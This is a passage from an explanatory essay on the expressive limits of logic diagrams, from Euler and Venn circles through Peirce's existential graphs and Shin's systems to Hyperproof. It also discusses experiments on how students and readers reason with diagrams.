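This argument needs all four trios, because three are not enough to force a fourfold overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the theorem correctly, but its example lists only three and leaves out the trio A, B and D. We can draw A, B and D so that each pair overlaps but there is a gap in the middle, and then draw a large circle C around them. Each of the three listed trios then shares a region, but no point is in all four circles. This drawing still goes beyond the premises, because it shows that nobody takes A, B and D together. By Helly's theorem, anyone who draws the encyclopedia's example with circles must either make that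 claim or show a fourfold overlap.

Dropping existential import removes the false conclusion, since the fourfold region may then be empty, but it doesn't change what we can draw. To record only that nobody takes all four exams, we must leave out the fourfold region and keep all the others, including one for each trio. By Helly's theorem, no arrangement of circles does this. The 2017 theorem still gives an observationally complete "diagram" for the statement, but only as a list of regions. A Venn diagram avoids the difficulty because its user can draw the fourfold region and shade it to mark it as empty.

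Shapes that bend inwards are not convex, so Helly's theorem does not apply to them. Lemon and Pratt found a different limit for these shapes if each is in one piece. Their example has nine musicians, whom we can arrange in a grid.

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | C |
| D | E | F |
| G | H | I |

Each row plays some piece of music as a trio, and so does each of the first two columns. Every pair in the last column (C and F, C and I, F and I) also plays some piece. Musicians who share neither a row nor a column never play together. The description allows C, F and I to play as a trio too, but no drawing can show them doing so.

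If each of the six trios had its own spot on the page where its members' shapes overlapped, each musician's shape would connect the spot for a row to the spot for a column. The nine shapes would then join each of the three row spots to each of the three column spots. This is the old puzzle of connecting three houses to gas, water and electricity without crossing any pipes, which is impossible on a flat surface. The shapes of two musicians who never play together would have to overlap somewhere. Someone who relied on the drawing would wrongly conclude that C, F and I never play as a trio. Here the page prevents an overlap that the premises allow, whereas in the exam example it forced one that they did not require.

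As far as Lemon and Pratt knew, flat drawings are safe for up to three sets with convex shapes and up to eight with one-piece shapes of any kind. They knew of no limit for sets drawn in several pieces, but thought such systems too unconstrained to count as diagrams in any interesting sense. That definition may be too strict, but these systems do have a practical drawback, because a reader has to find every piece of a set before concluding that it is separate from another set.

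Lemon and Pratt also asked whether people make the mistakes that these limits would cause. Someone who solved the exam problem by picturing four circles would be expected to conclude, wrongly, that some student takes all four. Their evidence was informal, but people typically did not draw this conclusion. This suggests that people don't solve such problems by picturing circles, or at least don't trust everything in the picture.

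### Experiments with readers

None of these results shows that diagrams help people reason. Stapleton and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Sato, Mineshima and Takemura, in which people made inferences more accurately with Euler and Venn diagrams than with sentences. *Evaluating Free Rides and Observational Advantages in Set Visualizations* (Blake, Stapleton and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments that tested free rides and observational advantages directly.

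Each participant answered 20 multiple-choice questions about travellers. Each question gave five facts about visitors to five countries, such as "Everyone who visited Denmark visited Germany" and "No one visited both Germany and Mali". The participant had to choose the one statement that followed from them, or "none of the above". A reader of the diagram could always observe the right answer, but a reader of the sentences had to infer it. The right answer began with "Everyone" in ten questions and with "No one" in the other ten.

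The researchers compared sentences with three kinds of diagram. The Euler diagrams used circles, and the Venn diagrams five overlapping ellipses with shading for empty regions. In the linear diagrams, each set was a horizontal line, and the lines for sets with common members ran above one another for part of their length. The first experiment tested free rides, so the diagram groups saw a diagram together with the sentences. The second tested observational advantages, and the diagram groups saw only a diagram. In both experiments, another group saw only sentences. The researchers randomly assigned people to groups and analysed results from 404 people in the first experiment and 417 in the second.

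| Type of representation | Experiment 1: correct | Experiment 1: mean time | Experiment 2: correct | Experiment 2: mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences only | 51.1% | 47.6 s | 51.8% | 50.0 s |
| Euler diagram | 91.0% | 30.2 s | 90.7% | 24.3 s |
| Linear diagram | 87.6% | 29.5 s | 89.5% | 22.5 s |
| Venn diagram | 51.1% | 43.3 s | 60.0% | 36.8 s |

Euler and linear diagrams greatly improved accuracy and speed, and the differences between the two were not statistically significant. Venn diagrams gave no overall benefit when people also had the sentences, and a modest one when they did not. The overall figure for the first experiment combines two opposite effects. People with a Venn diagram and sentences scored 50.3 percent on "Everyone" questions, against 60.4 percent for people with sentences alone, but 51.8 percent on "No one" questions, against 41.8 percent.

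Dropout may have made Venn diagrams look better than they are, if the people who found the questions hardest were the most likely to leave. In the first experiment, 54 of the 125 people who dropped out were in the Venn group, compared with 11 in the Euler group. In the second, the sentence group lost the most people, 47 of 98, and the Venn group lost 36. This uneven dropout makes the comparison between Venn diagrams and sentences uncertain, but it can hardly explain the much larger advantage of Euler and linear diagrams.

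All three kinds of diagram carried the same information and made the same answers observable, so observability cannot explain why Venn diagrams did so much worse. Blake and colleagues suggest that Venn diagrams give readers more to find on the page. To check that everyone who visited Uganda also visited Germany, a reader of the Euler diagram compares two circles. In the Venn diagram, the other four ellipses cut Uganda's ellipse into 16 pieces, and the reader has to find the unshaded ones and check that they all lie inside Germany's ellipse. The researchers offer this as speculation, and the diagrams also differed in shape and shading, but it fits the earlier warning from Stapleton and colleagues that observing a statement itself takes effort.

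The experiments provide little evidence about over-specificity. Participants received finished diagrams, so they never had to choose between drawings that fit the same facts. All the facts concerned "everyone" or "no one", which Euler diagrams without existential import express well. None of the answer options had the form "someone visited both", so participants had no opportunity to mistake an overlap between two circles for evidence that the sets share a member.

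## Peirce's added signs for "or", "not" and "some"

Venn dealt with over-specificity by no longer using the position of the circles to show how the sets relate. His circles overlap whatever the relation is, and the user shows it by shading the empty regions.

We shade the part of A outside B to record "All A are B", and the overlap to record "No A is B". If we do both, all of A is shaded, which means that nothing is A, as the two statements together imply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Euler could not show both statements in one diagram, because a circle can't be both inside another and apart from it.

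However, Venn had no mark to show that a region has members. In the table of printers, "yes", "no" and "either" covered everything we could know about a cell. A region in Venn's diagram can show only "no" or "either".

### A line that means "or"

The American logician Charles Sanders Peirce added the missing mark about twenty years later. He listed four things that Venn's diagrams could not express (existence, alternatives, probabilities and relations) and set out to add the first two. An "x" in a region means that the region has a member, and an "o", which replaces Venn's shading, means that it is empty. A line between two marks means that at least one of them is correct. Peirce probably replaced the shading because it is hard to draw a line from one shaded area to another.

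The encyclopedia's example is "All A are B or some A is B", drawn with two overlapping circles. An "o" in the part of A outside B means "All A are B", and an "x" in the overlap means "Some A is B". Separate marks would mean that both statements are true. A line joining them changes the meaning to "at least one is true".

The two circles divide the page into four regions, each of which may or may not have members, so there are 16 possible patterns. The statement rules out only the four in which A has members outside B and none inside. Separate marks cannot do this, for the same reason that marks in single cells could not link two printers, but Peirce's line can because it applies to two regions together.

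Joining "x" marks also helps when a new circle splits a region that has a member. If we know that some A is B and then add a circle C, we put an "x" in each part of the overlap between A and B and join the marks.

More complicated alternatives are harder to draw. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, either every A is B and the two sets share a member, or they share none and B has a member outside A. Each alternative needs two marks, but a line can join only single marks, and separate lines all have to hold at once. We therefore have to pair each mark from one alternative with each mark from the other, which gives four lines:

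| One end of the line | Other end of the line |
|---|---|
| "o" in A only | "o" in the overlap |
| "o" in A only | "x" in B only |
| "x" in the overlap | "o" in the overlap |
| "x" in the overlap | "x" in B only |

The third line adds no information, because the overlap must either have a member or be empty, but a reader has to work that out. The number of lines also grows quickly. Three alternatives with three marks each would need 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 lines, each joining three marks. Peirce remarked on the "great complexity" of such diagrams. According to the encyclopedia, he had by then lost most of what made Euler's circles visual.

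### Joining whole diagrams

In 1994 the philosopher Sun-Joo Shin recovered some of this clarity with two revised systems. The first, Venn-I, uses Venn's shading and Peirce's "x", and allows lines only between one "x" and another. It can express Euler's troublesome premises, "No A is B" and "Some C is A", in one diagram. We draw three overlapping circles and shade the two regions that lie in both A and B. C and A also share two regions, so we put an "x" in each and join them with a line. One "x" is in a shaded region, which is empty, so something must exist in the other region. That region is in C but outside B, so some C is not B.

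Venn-I can't express "All A are B or some A is B", because the first alternative concerns an empty region. Shin's second system, Venn-II, adds a line between whole diagrams, each in its own rectangle. The statement that took Peirce four lines then needs two ordinary diagrams, each with one shaded region and one "x".

Peirce had also proposed six rules for changing one diagram into another, but they turned out to be incomplete. He had no precise way to check them because he did not separate the rules for forming diagrams from the rules for what they mean. Shin separated the two and proved that both of her systems are *sound*, meaning that the rules lead only to conclusions that follow, and *complete*, meaning that they lead to every conclusion that follows.

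She also proved that Venn-II has the same expressive power as the part of first-order logic that has only one-place predicates and no sign for identity ("is the same thing as"). First-order logic is the standard formal language for statements with "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some". Its predicates can have one place, as in "x is a judge", or more, as in "x defeated y".

This is because the truth of such a statement about two sets depends only on which of the four regions have members, so there are at most 16 patterns of empty and non-empty regions. For each pattern that makes the statement true, we can draw a diagram with every region either shaded or marked "x", and then join all these diagrams with lines. The result means the same as the statement. This method always works but can use many more diagrams than necessary. For "All A are B or some A is B", it would use 12 diagrams where two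 are enough, and with three sets there are 256 patterns to check.

Venn-II can't express "exactly one". Two "x" marks in a region might stand for the same thing, so they don't show that it has two members, and only shading limits how many it has. *The Expressiveness of Spider Diagrams* (Stapleton, Howse and colleagues, 2004) studies a system that can. A "spider" is a dot, or several dots joined by lines, that stands for one thing, and different spiders always stand for different things. A shaded region has no members except those that spiders stand for. Three separate dots in the shaded part of "vans" outside "cars" therefore mean that exactly three vans are not cars. Unlike the printer table, a spider diagram can also express that exactly two printers have function F1 without showing which two, by having two separate dots in a shaded circle F1.

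A spider with feet in two regions stands for something in one region or the other. It replaces two diagrams joined by "or", so ten spiders can replace as many as 1,024 diagrams. Stapleton and colleagues proved that spider diagrams can express exactly what one-place logic with identity can. The harder half of the proof was finding an equivalent diagram for every sentence. With identity, a sentence can express how many things are in a region, so listing which regions are empty and which are occupied is no longer enough. But any one sentence can distinguish numbers only up to some limit, and they showed that a finite set of situations is enough to classify all the situations in which the sentence is true.

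### Existential graphs

None of these systems can express relations such as "John loves Mary". Peirce complained that Venn's diagrams could not be extended to relations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce’s Deductive Logic* argues that this was a main motive for his next invention. He borrowed an idea from chemistry. Just as each kind of atom has a fixed number of bonds, each predicate has a fixed number of loose ends, where we can attach names or other predicates. "Loves" has two loose ends and "gives" has three.

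In Peirce's *existential graphs*, the blank page stands for whatever is true. Writing two statements side by side means "and". A closed curve, called a *cut*, means "not" and applies to everything inside it. A heavy line means "something". Bellucci and Pietarinen (2016) report that Peirce replaced the curves with brackets in a dictionary entry, and the table below does the same.

| Statement | Graph | Literal meaning |
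|---|---|---|
| P and Q | P Q | P and Q |
| Not P | (P) | Not P |
| If P then Q | (P (Q)) | Not: P and not Q |
| P or Q | ((P) (Q)) | Not: not P and not Q |
| Some A is B | A—B | Something is A and B |
| Every A is B | (A—(—B)) | Not: something is A and not B |

The last graph takes three steps. We join A and B with a heavy line, which means that something is both. We then draw a curve around B, letting the line cross it, so that the graph means "Something is A and not B". Finally, we draw a larger curve around everything to negate it, so that the graph now means "Nothing is A and not B", or "Every A is B".

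Peirce needed no separate sign for "all", because the position of a line shows whether it means "all" or "some". Suppose we are talking about people. We draw a small curve inside a larger one and write "loves" in the small curve. If the lover's line runs out into the space between the curves and the loved person's line stays inside the small curve, the graph means that everyone loves someone. If we then extend the loved person's line across both curves onto the open page, the graph means that there is someone whom everyone loves.

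A heavy line also expresses identity, because both its ends stand for the same individual. If the middle of the line passes through a small empty curve, the ends stand for different individuals. We can therefore write "at least two things are A" by attaching an A to each end of such a line.

Jay Zeman (1964) and Don Roberts (1973) proved that existential graphs are equivalent to first-order logic with identity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The signs are enough to express any formula of that logic because "all" can be rewritten as "not some not", and we have just built "or" and "if" from "and" and "not". Conversely, we can turn a graph into a formula by reading it from the outermost curve inwards.

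According to *A Comprehensive Tutorial on over 100 Years of Diagrammatic Representations* (2024), Peirce's graphs with heavy lines correspond only imperfectly to part of a standard logical language for database queries, and this has confused later work on Peirce. *Notes to Peirce's Deductive Logic* (Shin and Hammer, 2013) mentions an unsettled question that Dau raised in 2006 about one of the rules.

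Peirce also gave the graphs rules of inference. *Iconic logic* (2024) restates the rules for graphs without heavy lines as three pairs. We may draw or remove a double curve with nothing between its two rings. We may erase anything inside an even number of curves (including none), and insert anything inside an odd number. We may copy a graph within the same area or into one nested inside it, or remove such a copy. These rules are sound and complete.

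For example, suppose P is true and so is "if P then Q". The page contains P and (P (Q)). The inner P is a copy of the outer one, so we can remove it, which leaves P and ((Q)). Removing the double curve then gives P and Q. We had to apply two rules to reach the conclusion, which did not appear when we drew the premises.

In one manuscript on the transcription site FromThePage, Peirce wrote that the graphs were meant for studying logic and were "not intended as a calculus". He was discussing a procedure for testing whether a graph without heavy lines could be true, which he thought required so little intelligence that someone might build a machine to do it.

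### Whether the signs are still pictures

Barwise and Etchemendy concluded in 1995 that there is "no principled distinction" between proof systems that use text and those that use diagrams. The results on Venn-II and existential graphs support this conclusion. Soundness and completeness depend on exact rules for forming and interpreting expressions, and we can give such rules for curves as well as for letters. Peirce's use of brackets in place of curves also supports the conclusion, because none of the proofs depends on the shape.

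Peirce intended his graphs to be *iconic*, meaning they should resemble what they represent. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird argued in *Peirce, logic diagrams, and the elementary operations of reasoning* (2002) that this is impossible for negation and for possibility as such. A heavy line does have something in common with its meaning, since one unbroken line stands for one individual. But a ring around "it is sunny" does not look like the absence of sunshine, so a reader has to learn what it means.

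Peirce's own history supports this. In 1897 he published an earlier system, *entitative graphs*, in which writing P and Q side by side meant "P or Q". In his later system, the same marks meant "P and Q". A ring, which Peirce used for "not", shows membership in a set in Euler's diagrams.

Peirce argued that his ring was less arbitrary than it looks. Bellucci and Pietarinen explain that he took "if" as the basic idea and derived "not" from it. A curve containing P and a second, inner curve means that if P is true, so is whatever is in the inner curve. Filling the inner curve with black, which stands for "everything is true", makes the graph mean that if P is true, everything is, which amounts to denying P. Peirce then shrank the black spot until it disappeared, leaving a single ring around P. In 1906 he took back this last step because he decided that without at least a tiny spot, the ring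 means only "If P, then", with nothing after it. So even on his own account, the reader has to know that the ring contains a spot too small to see.

*Iconic logic* treats resemblance as a matter of degree and proposes to increase it. Peirce occasionally shaded the areas inside an odd number of curves, but found this "insufferably inconvenient" to draw. Software removes that difficulty, and the review argues that shading suits negation because people in many cultures associate dark colours with negative things. Shading may well make the graphs easier to learn and follow, since readers can see whether an area is dark more easily than they can count the curves around it. However, associating dark colours with bad things does not make them resemble falsity. The graphs still rely on a special sign for denial, though some pictures may be able to convey one without it.

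The two positions are compatible, because Barwise and Etchemendy's claim is about what counts as rigorous proof and Johnson-Laird's is about how a sign gets its meaning. The proofs of expressive power can't refute Johnson-Laird, since they would be just as valid if the signs looked different. Peirce's graphs can still be called diagrams if we accept the philosopher Catherine Legg's view that a logical diagram includes both the "picture on a page" and the rule-governed practices of people who reason with it.

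### One graph, several sentences

In 2002 Shin proposed a different way to read existential graphs, which she thought brought out what is diagrammatic about them. Traditionally, readers work inwards and translate the graph using only "and" and "not". With Shin's method, they can recognise certain arrangements and read (P (Q)) directly as "if P then Q" and (P Q) as "not P or not Q".

The graph ((R) (S)) then has four correct readings: "not both not R and not S", "R or S", "if not R then S", and "not not R or not not S". In an ordinary logical language these are four different formulas, and anyone replacing one with another has to prove that they are equivalent. The graph requires no such proof because all four readings describe the same drawing.

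Bellucci and Pietarinen object that this does not separate diagrams from text. Suppose a written language has only "and" and "not". If we adopt the rule that "not (not R and not S)" may be read as "R or S", its formulas will also have several readings. They argue that Shin can avoid this result only by refusing to count a translation from one written language into another as a reading, but that would assume the distinction she set out to establish. This seems right, because the saving comes from having few signs, and a written language can also have few signs.

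Bellucci and Pietarinen attribute the difference to the curve's double role, since it both means "not" and shows what the "not" applies to. For example, "It isn't true that it's sunny and it's windy", adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, can mean either that it isn't both sunny and windy, or that it isn't sunny but is windy. Someone drawing a graph has to put "windy" either inside the curve or outside it, so they can't keep the ambiguity. Bellucci and Pietarinen describe this in Shimojima's terms as a special kind of specificity, because the graph can't show an operation without also showing its scope. This is usually an advantage, because the speaker had one of the meanings in mind. But it could be a problem for someone recording a witness's ambiguous sentence, because they would have to choose an interpretation.

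### Reversing the colours

Bonchi, Di Giorgio and colleagues (2025), in *The calculus of neo-Peircean relations*, present a system of *string diagrams*, in which labelled boxes stand for relations and wires stand for the things they relate. The system is closely related to Peirce's graphs and can express everything that first-order logic can. It uses two colours instead of Peirce's ring for "not".

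There are two ways to connect a pair of boxes. Let both stand for "has met". In white, connecting x to z through a shared wire means that there is some person whom x has met and who has met z, so x and z have an acquaintance in common. In black, the same connection means that for every person, either x has met them or they have met z. Between them, in other words, x and z have met everybody. The formal definitions for relations R and S are:

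- white: the pairs (x, z) for which some y satisfies R(x, y) and S(y, z)
- black: the pairs (x, z) for which every y satisfies R(x, y) or S(y, z)

White diagrams express "some" and "and", while black ones express "all" and "or". To negate a diagram, we take its mirror image and reverse all the colours, as in a photographic negative. (The mirror image is needed because the operation also swaps the two ends of the relation.)

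The system's only rule of deduction is to replace part of a diagram with an equal part. Bonchi and colleagues prove that its axioms are complete, so every valid statement of first-order logic has a proof of this kind. In 1941, the logician Alfred Tarski asked for a complete set of axioms for Peirce's older, written calculus of relations, and later work showed that no finite set exists. The new system avoids that result by being more expressive than the old calculus.

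The colours are still conventions, so this does not answer Johnson-Laird. Bonchi and colleagues also show that an ordinary written grammar can specify their diagrams, which fits well with Barwise and Etchemendy's view.

### Which free rides survive

Shading preserves the free rides that Euler's circles gave for "every" and "no". For the baking competition, we shade the two regions inside "prizewinners" but outside "entrants", and the two regions inside both "entrants" and "judges". The overlap of "prizewinners" and "judges" consists of one region from each pair, so it is now fully shaded, which shows without further drawing that no prizewinner is a judge. The poor results for Venn diagrams in Blake and colleagues' experiments suggest that this may still be hard to see.

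Peirce's "o" keeps this advantage as long as each mark stands alone, but largely loses it once lines join the marks. Suppose a diagram shows "All A are B or some A is B" with a line from an "o" in the part of A outside B to an "x" in the overlap. If we then learn that some A is not B, we add an "x" next to the "o". The new "x" contradicts the "o", so the "x" in the overlap must be correct, and some A is B. But the overlap looks the same as before, so the reader has to notice the conflict, follow the line and draw the conclusion, much as with a sentence containing "or".

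The order of drawing can matter. With Euler's premises, "No A is B" and "Some C is A", we could shade first. Only one of the two regions shared by C and A would then be open, so we would put a single "x" there, and "Some C is not B" would be visible immediately. The person drawing would have done part of the reader's reasoning by ruling out the shaded region before placing the mark.

In Venn-II, each of the joined diagrams is easy to read, but a conclusion follows only if it holds in all of them. Euler used the same method with his three drawings. The line between the rectangles marks them as alternatives, which nothing on Euler's page did, but the reader still has to check just as many cases.

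Existential graphs keep free rides of a different kind. Statements on the same part of the page have no order, so "P and Q" and "Q and P" are one graph, and no rule is needed to get from one to the other. The equivalences that Shin pointed out also come free. But Euler's best-known free ride is gone. If every A is B and every B is C, we can draw circle A inside B and B inside C, and A is then inside C. With existential graphs, we start from (A—(—B)) and (B—(—C)) and have to do the following:

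1. Copy the second graph into the inner curve of the first, next to B.
2. Join the heavy lines of the two Bs, so that they stand for the same thing.
3. Remove the inner B, which is now a copy of the outer one.
4. Remove the double curve that this leaves around C.
5. Erase the remaining B.

The result is (A—(—C)), which means "Every A is C". Each step follows a rule, and a computer could check it, but the reader does not see the conclusion just by looking at the premises.

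The added signs also make it possible to draw a contradiction. With Euler's circles, you can't draw A both inside B and apart from it, so someone who tries to draw conflicting premises gets stuck and may realise that something is wrong. With Shin's signs, you can put an "x" in a shaded region, and with Peirce's, you can write P next to a ring around P. Both drawings are complete and follow the rules, so the reader has to spot the conflict. Getting stuck with Euler's circles doesn't always mean the premises conflict, though, because "All A are B" and "No A is B" are both true if nothing is A, and the circles can't show that case.

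## Hyperproof: symbols for the unknown, and how students used them

Unlike Peirce, who added more signs to his diagrams, Barwise and Etchemendy kept their pictures fairly simple and put sentences next to them. Their program Hyperproof, released with a textbook in 1994, teaches beginners first-order logic. The upper part of its window shows blocks on a chessboard. Each block is a cube, a tetrahedron (four faces) or a dodecahedron (twelve faces), and is small, medium or large. The lower part lists sentences in logical notation, such as "Every small block adjoins a small cube".

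A picture of a board gives many specific facts at once: what each block is, where it stands, and which blocks are next to it. But a picture is poor at expressing indefinite facts ("there is a cube somewhere"), negative ones ("b is not large") and alternatives ("b or c is a cube"). Sentences express all of these easily. People combine pictures and sentences in everyday life, for example when they look for a house using a street map and a note that the house isn't on the main road.

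Barwise and Etchemendy also had a teaching reason for combining diagrams and sentences. According to *Contrasting the cognitive effects of graphical and sentential logic teaching* (Stenning, Cox and Oberlander, 1995), they believed that working with both would draw students' attention back to how sentences relate to what they mean, and that this would help students reason outside the logic class.

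A proof in Hyperproof is a series of steps, each following a rule the program can check. Some rules work only on sentences, as in an ordinary logic course, and the others involve the picture.

| Rule | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Apply | Adds information from the sentences to the picture |
| Observe | Writes down a sentence that the picture shows to be true |
| Assume | Starts a case by supposing something, in the picture or in words |
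| Close | Ends a case because it contradicts a sentence or the picture |
| Check truth of assumptions | Confirms that the current picture makes every assumption true |
| Exhaust | Declares that the cases cover every possibility |
| Merge | Draws what all the cases have in common |
| Inspect | Writes down a sentence that is true in all the cases |

A question may ask for the shape of a block or whether a sentence follows from the given information. Sometimes the right answer is that the information doesn't settle the question, and the student has to prove that too.

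### Leaving a size, a shape or a place open

With only ordinary pictures of blocks, the user would have to decide the size, shape and square of every block on the board. Hyperproof has several symbols that avoid this. If the user knows a block's shape but not its size, the program shows a cylinder with a badge for the shape. If the user knows the size but not the shape, it shows a paper bag of that size. A cylinder with a question mark on its badge means both are unknown. A block whose location is unknown sits beside the board.

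The cylinder and the bag have definite shapes, which the reader has to learn to ignore. In *Proof styles in multimodal reasoning*, Oberlander and colleagues compare the two symbols to variables. A paper bag covers three possibilities, one for each shape the object could have, and a cylinder with a question mark covers nine.

Each symbol leaves a property either completely settled or completely open. This is more restrictive than it was for the printers, because a block has three possible shapes. What someone knows about a block's shape can leave open any one shape, any two, or all three, which makes seven possible sets. Hyperproof's symbols cover only four of these, the three single shapes and the full set. A bag would be too vague for a block known to be either a cube or a tetrahedron, because it also allows a dodecahedron. Like the blanks in the printer table, symbols on separate blocks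 can't express a link between the blocks, such as "b is a cube or c is".

For these cases, the user can write a sentence or draw several boards as alternatives. Separate boards can express any "or" about the blocks, but this can require many boards. If five blocks are each either a cube or a tetrahedron, covering every combination takes 2^5 = 32 boards. A single board with five bags would cover them all, but it would fit 3^5 = 243 combinations, and the reader would have to use the sentences to exclude the other 211.

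### A proof about three blocks

One question from a Hyperproof exam shows how the symbols help. Three blocks stand side by side in a row, and nothing else is on the board. Their sizes and shapes are unknown, so the starting picture has three cylinders with question marks. The sentences are:

- Every small block adjoins a small cube.
- Every medium block adjoins a medium cube.
- No block is large.

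The student has to settle what can be known about the shape of each block, and whether there are at least two cubes.

The starting picture fits 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 boards, and the rule against large blocks reduces these to 216. The other two sentences leave only ten. Each end block has just one neighbour, the middle block, which must therefore be a cube of the same size as both ends. The middle block also needs a cube beside it, so at least one end must be a cube. Five of the nine possible pairs of shapes for the ends include a cube, and the row can be all small or all medium, which gives 2 × 5 = 10 boards.

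A student can prove the answer by drawing all ten boards in full. Each contains at least two cubes, so Inspect yields the sentence "There are at least two cubes". The middle block is a cube on every board, but the shapes of the end blocks vary, so the information doesn't determine them.

The other way is to settle one thing at a time:

1. Assume that the middle block is small. The picture now has a small paper bag between two cylinders with question marks.
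2. This block must adjoin a small cube. Assume that the cube is on the right.
3. Apply the sentences. The small cube on the right must itself adjoin a small cube, so the bag becomes a small cube. The left block must match it in size, so the cylinder becomes a small bag.
4. Go back to step 2 and assume instead that the small cube is on the left. The result is the mirror image.
5. Go back to step 1 and repeat everything for a medium middle block.

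This leaves four boards at the lowest level instead of ten, each with one paper bag for the end block that could have any shape. The four boards still cover every possibility. With three shapes for each bag, they make 12 combinations, but two rows, the ones with three cubes, are each counted twice, so there are ten different rows.

When the student merges the four boards, the result shows a cube of unknown size between two question marks. It correctly leaves the shapes of the end blocks open, but it no longer shows that at least one of them is a cube, because that fact links two symbols. It also no longer shows that the blocks are the same size. The student needs Inspect to record "There are at least two cubes" as a sentence, the kind of fact Barwise and Etchemendy wanted sentences for.

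The saving grows with the size of the problem. Suppose there is a second row of three blocks elsewhere on the board, under the same rules. Someone who draws only complete boards needs 10 × 10 = 100 of them, because each arrangement of one row can go with any arrangement of the other. With the symbols, a student can work through four cases for one row while leaving the other as question marks, then switch rows and work through four more, for a total of 8 cases.

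With a single row, the layered method may not save any work. Oberlander and colleagues compared two students, C2 and C14, who both achieved every goal in this question. C2 worked through a flat list of cases, while C14 used nested cases, including the picture in step 2 above. C14's proof was longer and took more time because each intermediate picture is also a step.

### Two logic courses at Stanford

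Stenning and his colleagues used Hyperproof to test their theory that graphics make reasoning easier by limiting what a user can leave unspecified. They compared two introductory logic courses at Stanford and first published the results in *Graphical effects in learning logic* (Cox, Stenning and Oberlander, 1994). Twenty-two first-year students completed the first course in autumn 1992, using Hyperproof and its textbook. Thirteen completed the second the following spring, using a conventional textbook that taught proof as the manipulation of sentences. The second class also did its exercises in Hyperproof, so that both classes worked on a computer, but its chessboard stayed empty. Each course lasted one quarter, with 72 computer exercises in the first and 77 in the second.

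The researchers could not assign students to courses at random. The students did not know when they enrolled that the courses differed, and all were undergraduates who had to take elementary logic. But 8 of the original 30 students left the Hyperproof class and 9 of 22 left the conventional one, at least partly because students commonly sign up for more courses than they mean to finish.

Both classes took two paper tests before the course and different versions of them afterwards. The "blocks world" test showed blocks on a board, with statements in English about which name belonged to which block. Students had to judge what they could or couldn't prove from this information.

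The other test used items modelled on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an admissions test for American graduate schools. Some were puzzles with a single solution, or nearly so, which the researchers called *determinate*. In one, six people need offices in a row, and the clues concern who smokes, who talks and who needs silence. Only one order fits: Parker, Allen, White, Black, Green, Braun. A diagram of the row helps because each clue fills in more of it. For the remaining items, students analysed short arguments. In one, an island had a disease known to come from mercury in drinking water, but no industry to pollute the water, and students had to work out what followed. No single picture can show what is known about the island.

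The researchers divided each class by how well students did on the determinate puzzles before the course. The two courses had opposite effects on these groups' blocks test results.

| Course | Stronger at determinate puzzles | Weaker at determinate puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperproof | Improved | Declined slightly |
| Conventional | Declined | Improved slightly |

The interaction between course, prior skill and time was statistically significant (F(1, 26) = 9.45, p < 0.01). In the Hyperproof class, the two groups began level and the stronger one finished clearly ahead, whereas in the conventional class the stronger group began ahead and the two finished level. When Stenning and colleagues looked at individual questions, the stronger students in the conventional class seemed to have got worse at judging whether a statement was independent of the given facts. A student can answer such a question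 by constructing two boards that fit the facts, one where the statement is true and one where it is false. The researchers suggest that the sentence-based course discouraged these students from using a method that suited them.

The GRE items gave less support to the theory. Both classes improved on the determinate puzzles, but the Hyperproof class did not improve significantly more, even though these were the problems that suited diagrams. The conventional class improved more on the argument items. Cox and colleagues point out that the blocks test supplied a picture, whereas students had to make their own for the GRE puzzles, which may explain the difference. The students' rough work also followed a different pattern from the blocks test. Weaker students in the Hyperproof class moved towards the kinds of diagrams and tables that an exam guide recommended, while weaker students in the conventional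 class moved away from them.

### What two small classes can show

Each method was used in only one class, so its effect can't be separated from anything else that distinguished the classes, such as the term, the teaching and who dropped out. A significance test doesn't help with this, since it only addresses chance variation between students. The samples were also small. Only 16 of the 22 Hyperproof students and all 13 in the conventional class took both sets of paper tests. That makes 29, although the published statistics imply 30. Either way, the four groups in the table averaged between seven and eight students.

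A further problem with the conventional class is that its two groups already differed on the blocks test at the start. The researchers could not explain this difference and thought it might reflect selection. If part of the gap was due to luck on the day, it would have narrowed in the second test whatever the course. The Hyperproof half of the result is more convincing because a gap opened up in that class, which this kind of narrowing can't explain.

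Stenning and colleagues call the study a "useful existence proof" that logic courses can improve reasoning in other areas. Even this is hard to establish, because the study had no comparison group without a logic course. Practice or an easier second test could have raised both classes' scores on the puzzles, and the researchers warned against directly comparing scores from before and after. They also did not declare either method better. This was the first course taught with Hyperproof, the teachers were highly skilled, and the teacher of the conventional course put unusual emphasis on what sentences mean. The study does give a reason to look for opposite effects in different students, which a comparison of class averages could miss.

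Monaghan and Stenning (1998), in *Effects of representational modality and thinking style on learning*, looked for such effects with better matched groups. They paired 17 students by their scores on several tests and put the members of each pair in different groups. In lessons of up to an hour, nine students learned to solve syllogisms with Euler circles and eight with rules for sentences. The two methods had corresponding stages, so the researchers could compare errors at each stage. When students had to combine the premises, those with high GRE puzzle scores made fewer errors than low scorers with circles, but more with sentences. This matches the Stanford pattern on a different kind of problem and makes it less likely that the earlier result came only from differences between the students who chose each class. However, the experiment was very small, and it measured how students performed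 during a lesson rather than how they reasoned afterwards.

### Flat and layered proofs

Hyperproof also recorded the students' work in their final exam, so researchers could see how they used the symbols for unknown properties. Oberlander, Cox and colleagues (1996), in *Individual differences in proof structures following multimodal logic teaching*, analysed the proofs of all 22 students in the Hyperproof class. Of these students, 13 were stronger at determinate puzzles and nine were weaker. Two of the four exam questions began with complete boards, and the other two could begin with open symbols.

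The researchers gave each picture in a proof one point for every size, shape and location it specified. Three complete blocks score 9. The picture in step 2 of the proof above, with a question mark, a small bag and a small cube, scores 6. They then plotted the scores through each proof. In some plots, the line jumped to the score for a complete board in each case, making a row of spikes. In others it rose in stages, as the student set up a partly open case and added detail to it. Two raters sorted all 88 plots into "spikey" and "layered" and disagreed on only two.

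On the questions that began with complete boards, both raters judged every proof spikey. On the other two, stronger students were more likely to produce layered proofs and weaker students to list complete cases, but there were many exceptions. The association was 0.43 on one question and 0.28 on the other (0 means no association), and only the first was statistically significant. *Proof styles in multimodal reasoning*, by Oberlander and colleagues, reports that the groups did not differ reliably in their exam scores, the time they took, or the length and depth of their proofs.

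The choice of rules gives a similar picture. The figures below are averages per student over the whole exam.

| Step | Stronger students | Weaker students |
|---|---|---|
| Assume a partly open board | 11 | 6.9 |
| Assume a complete board | 17 | 20.7 |
| Apply sentences to the picture | 4.7 | 2.7 |
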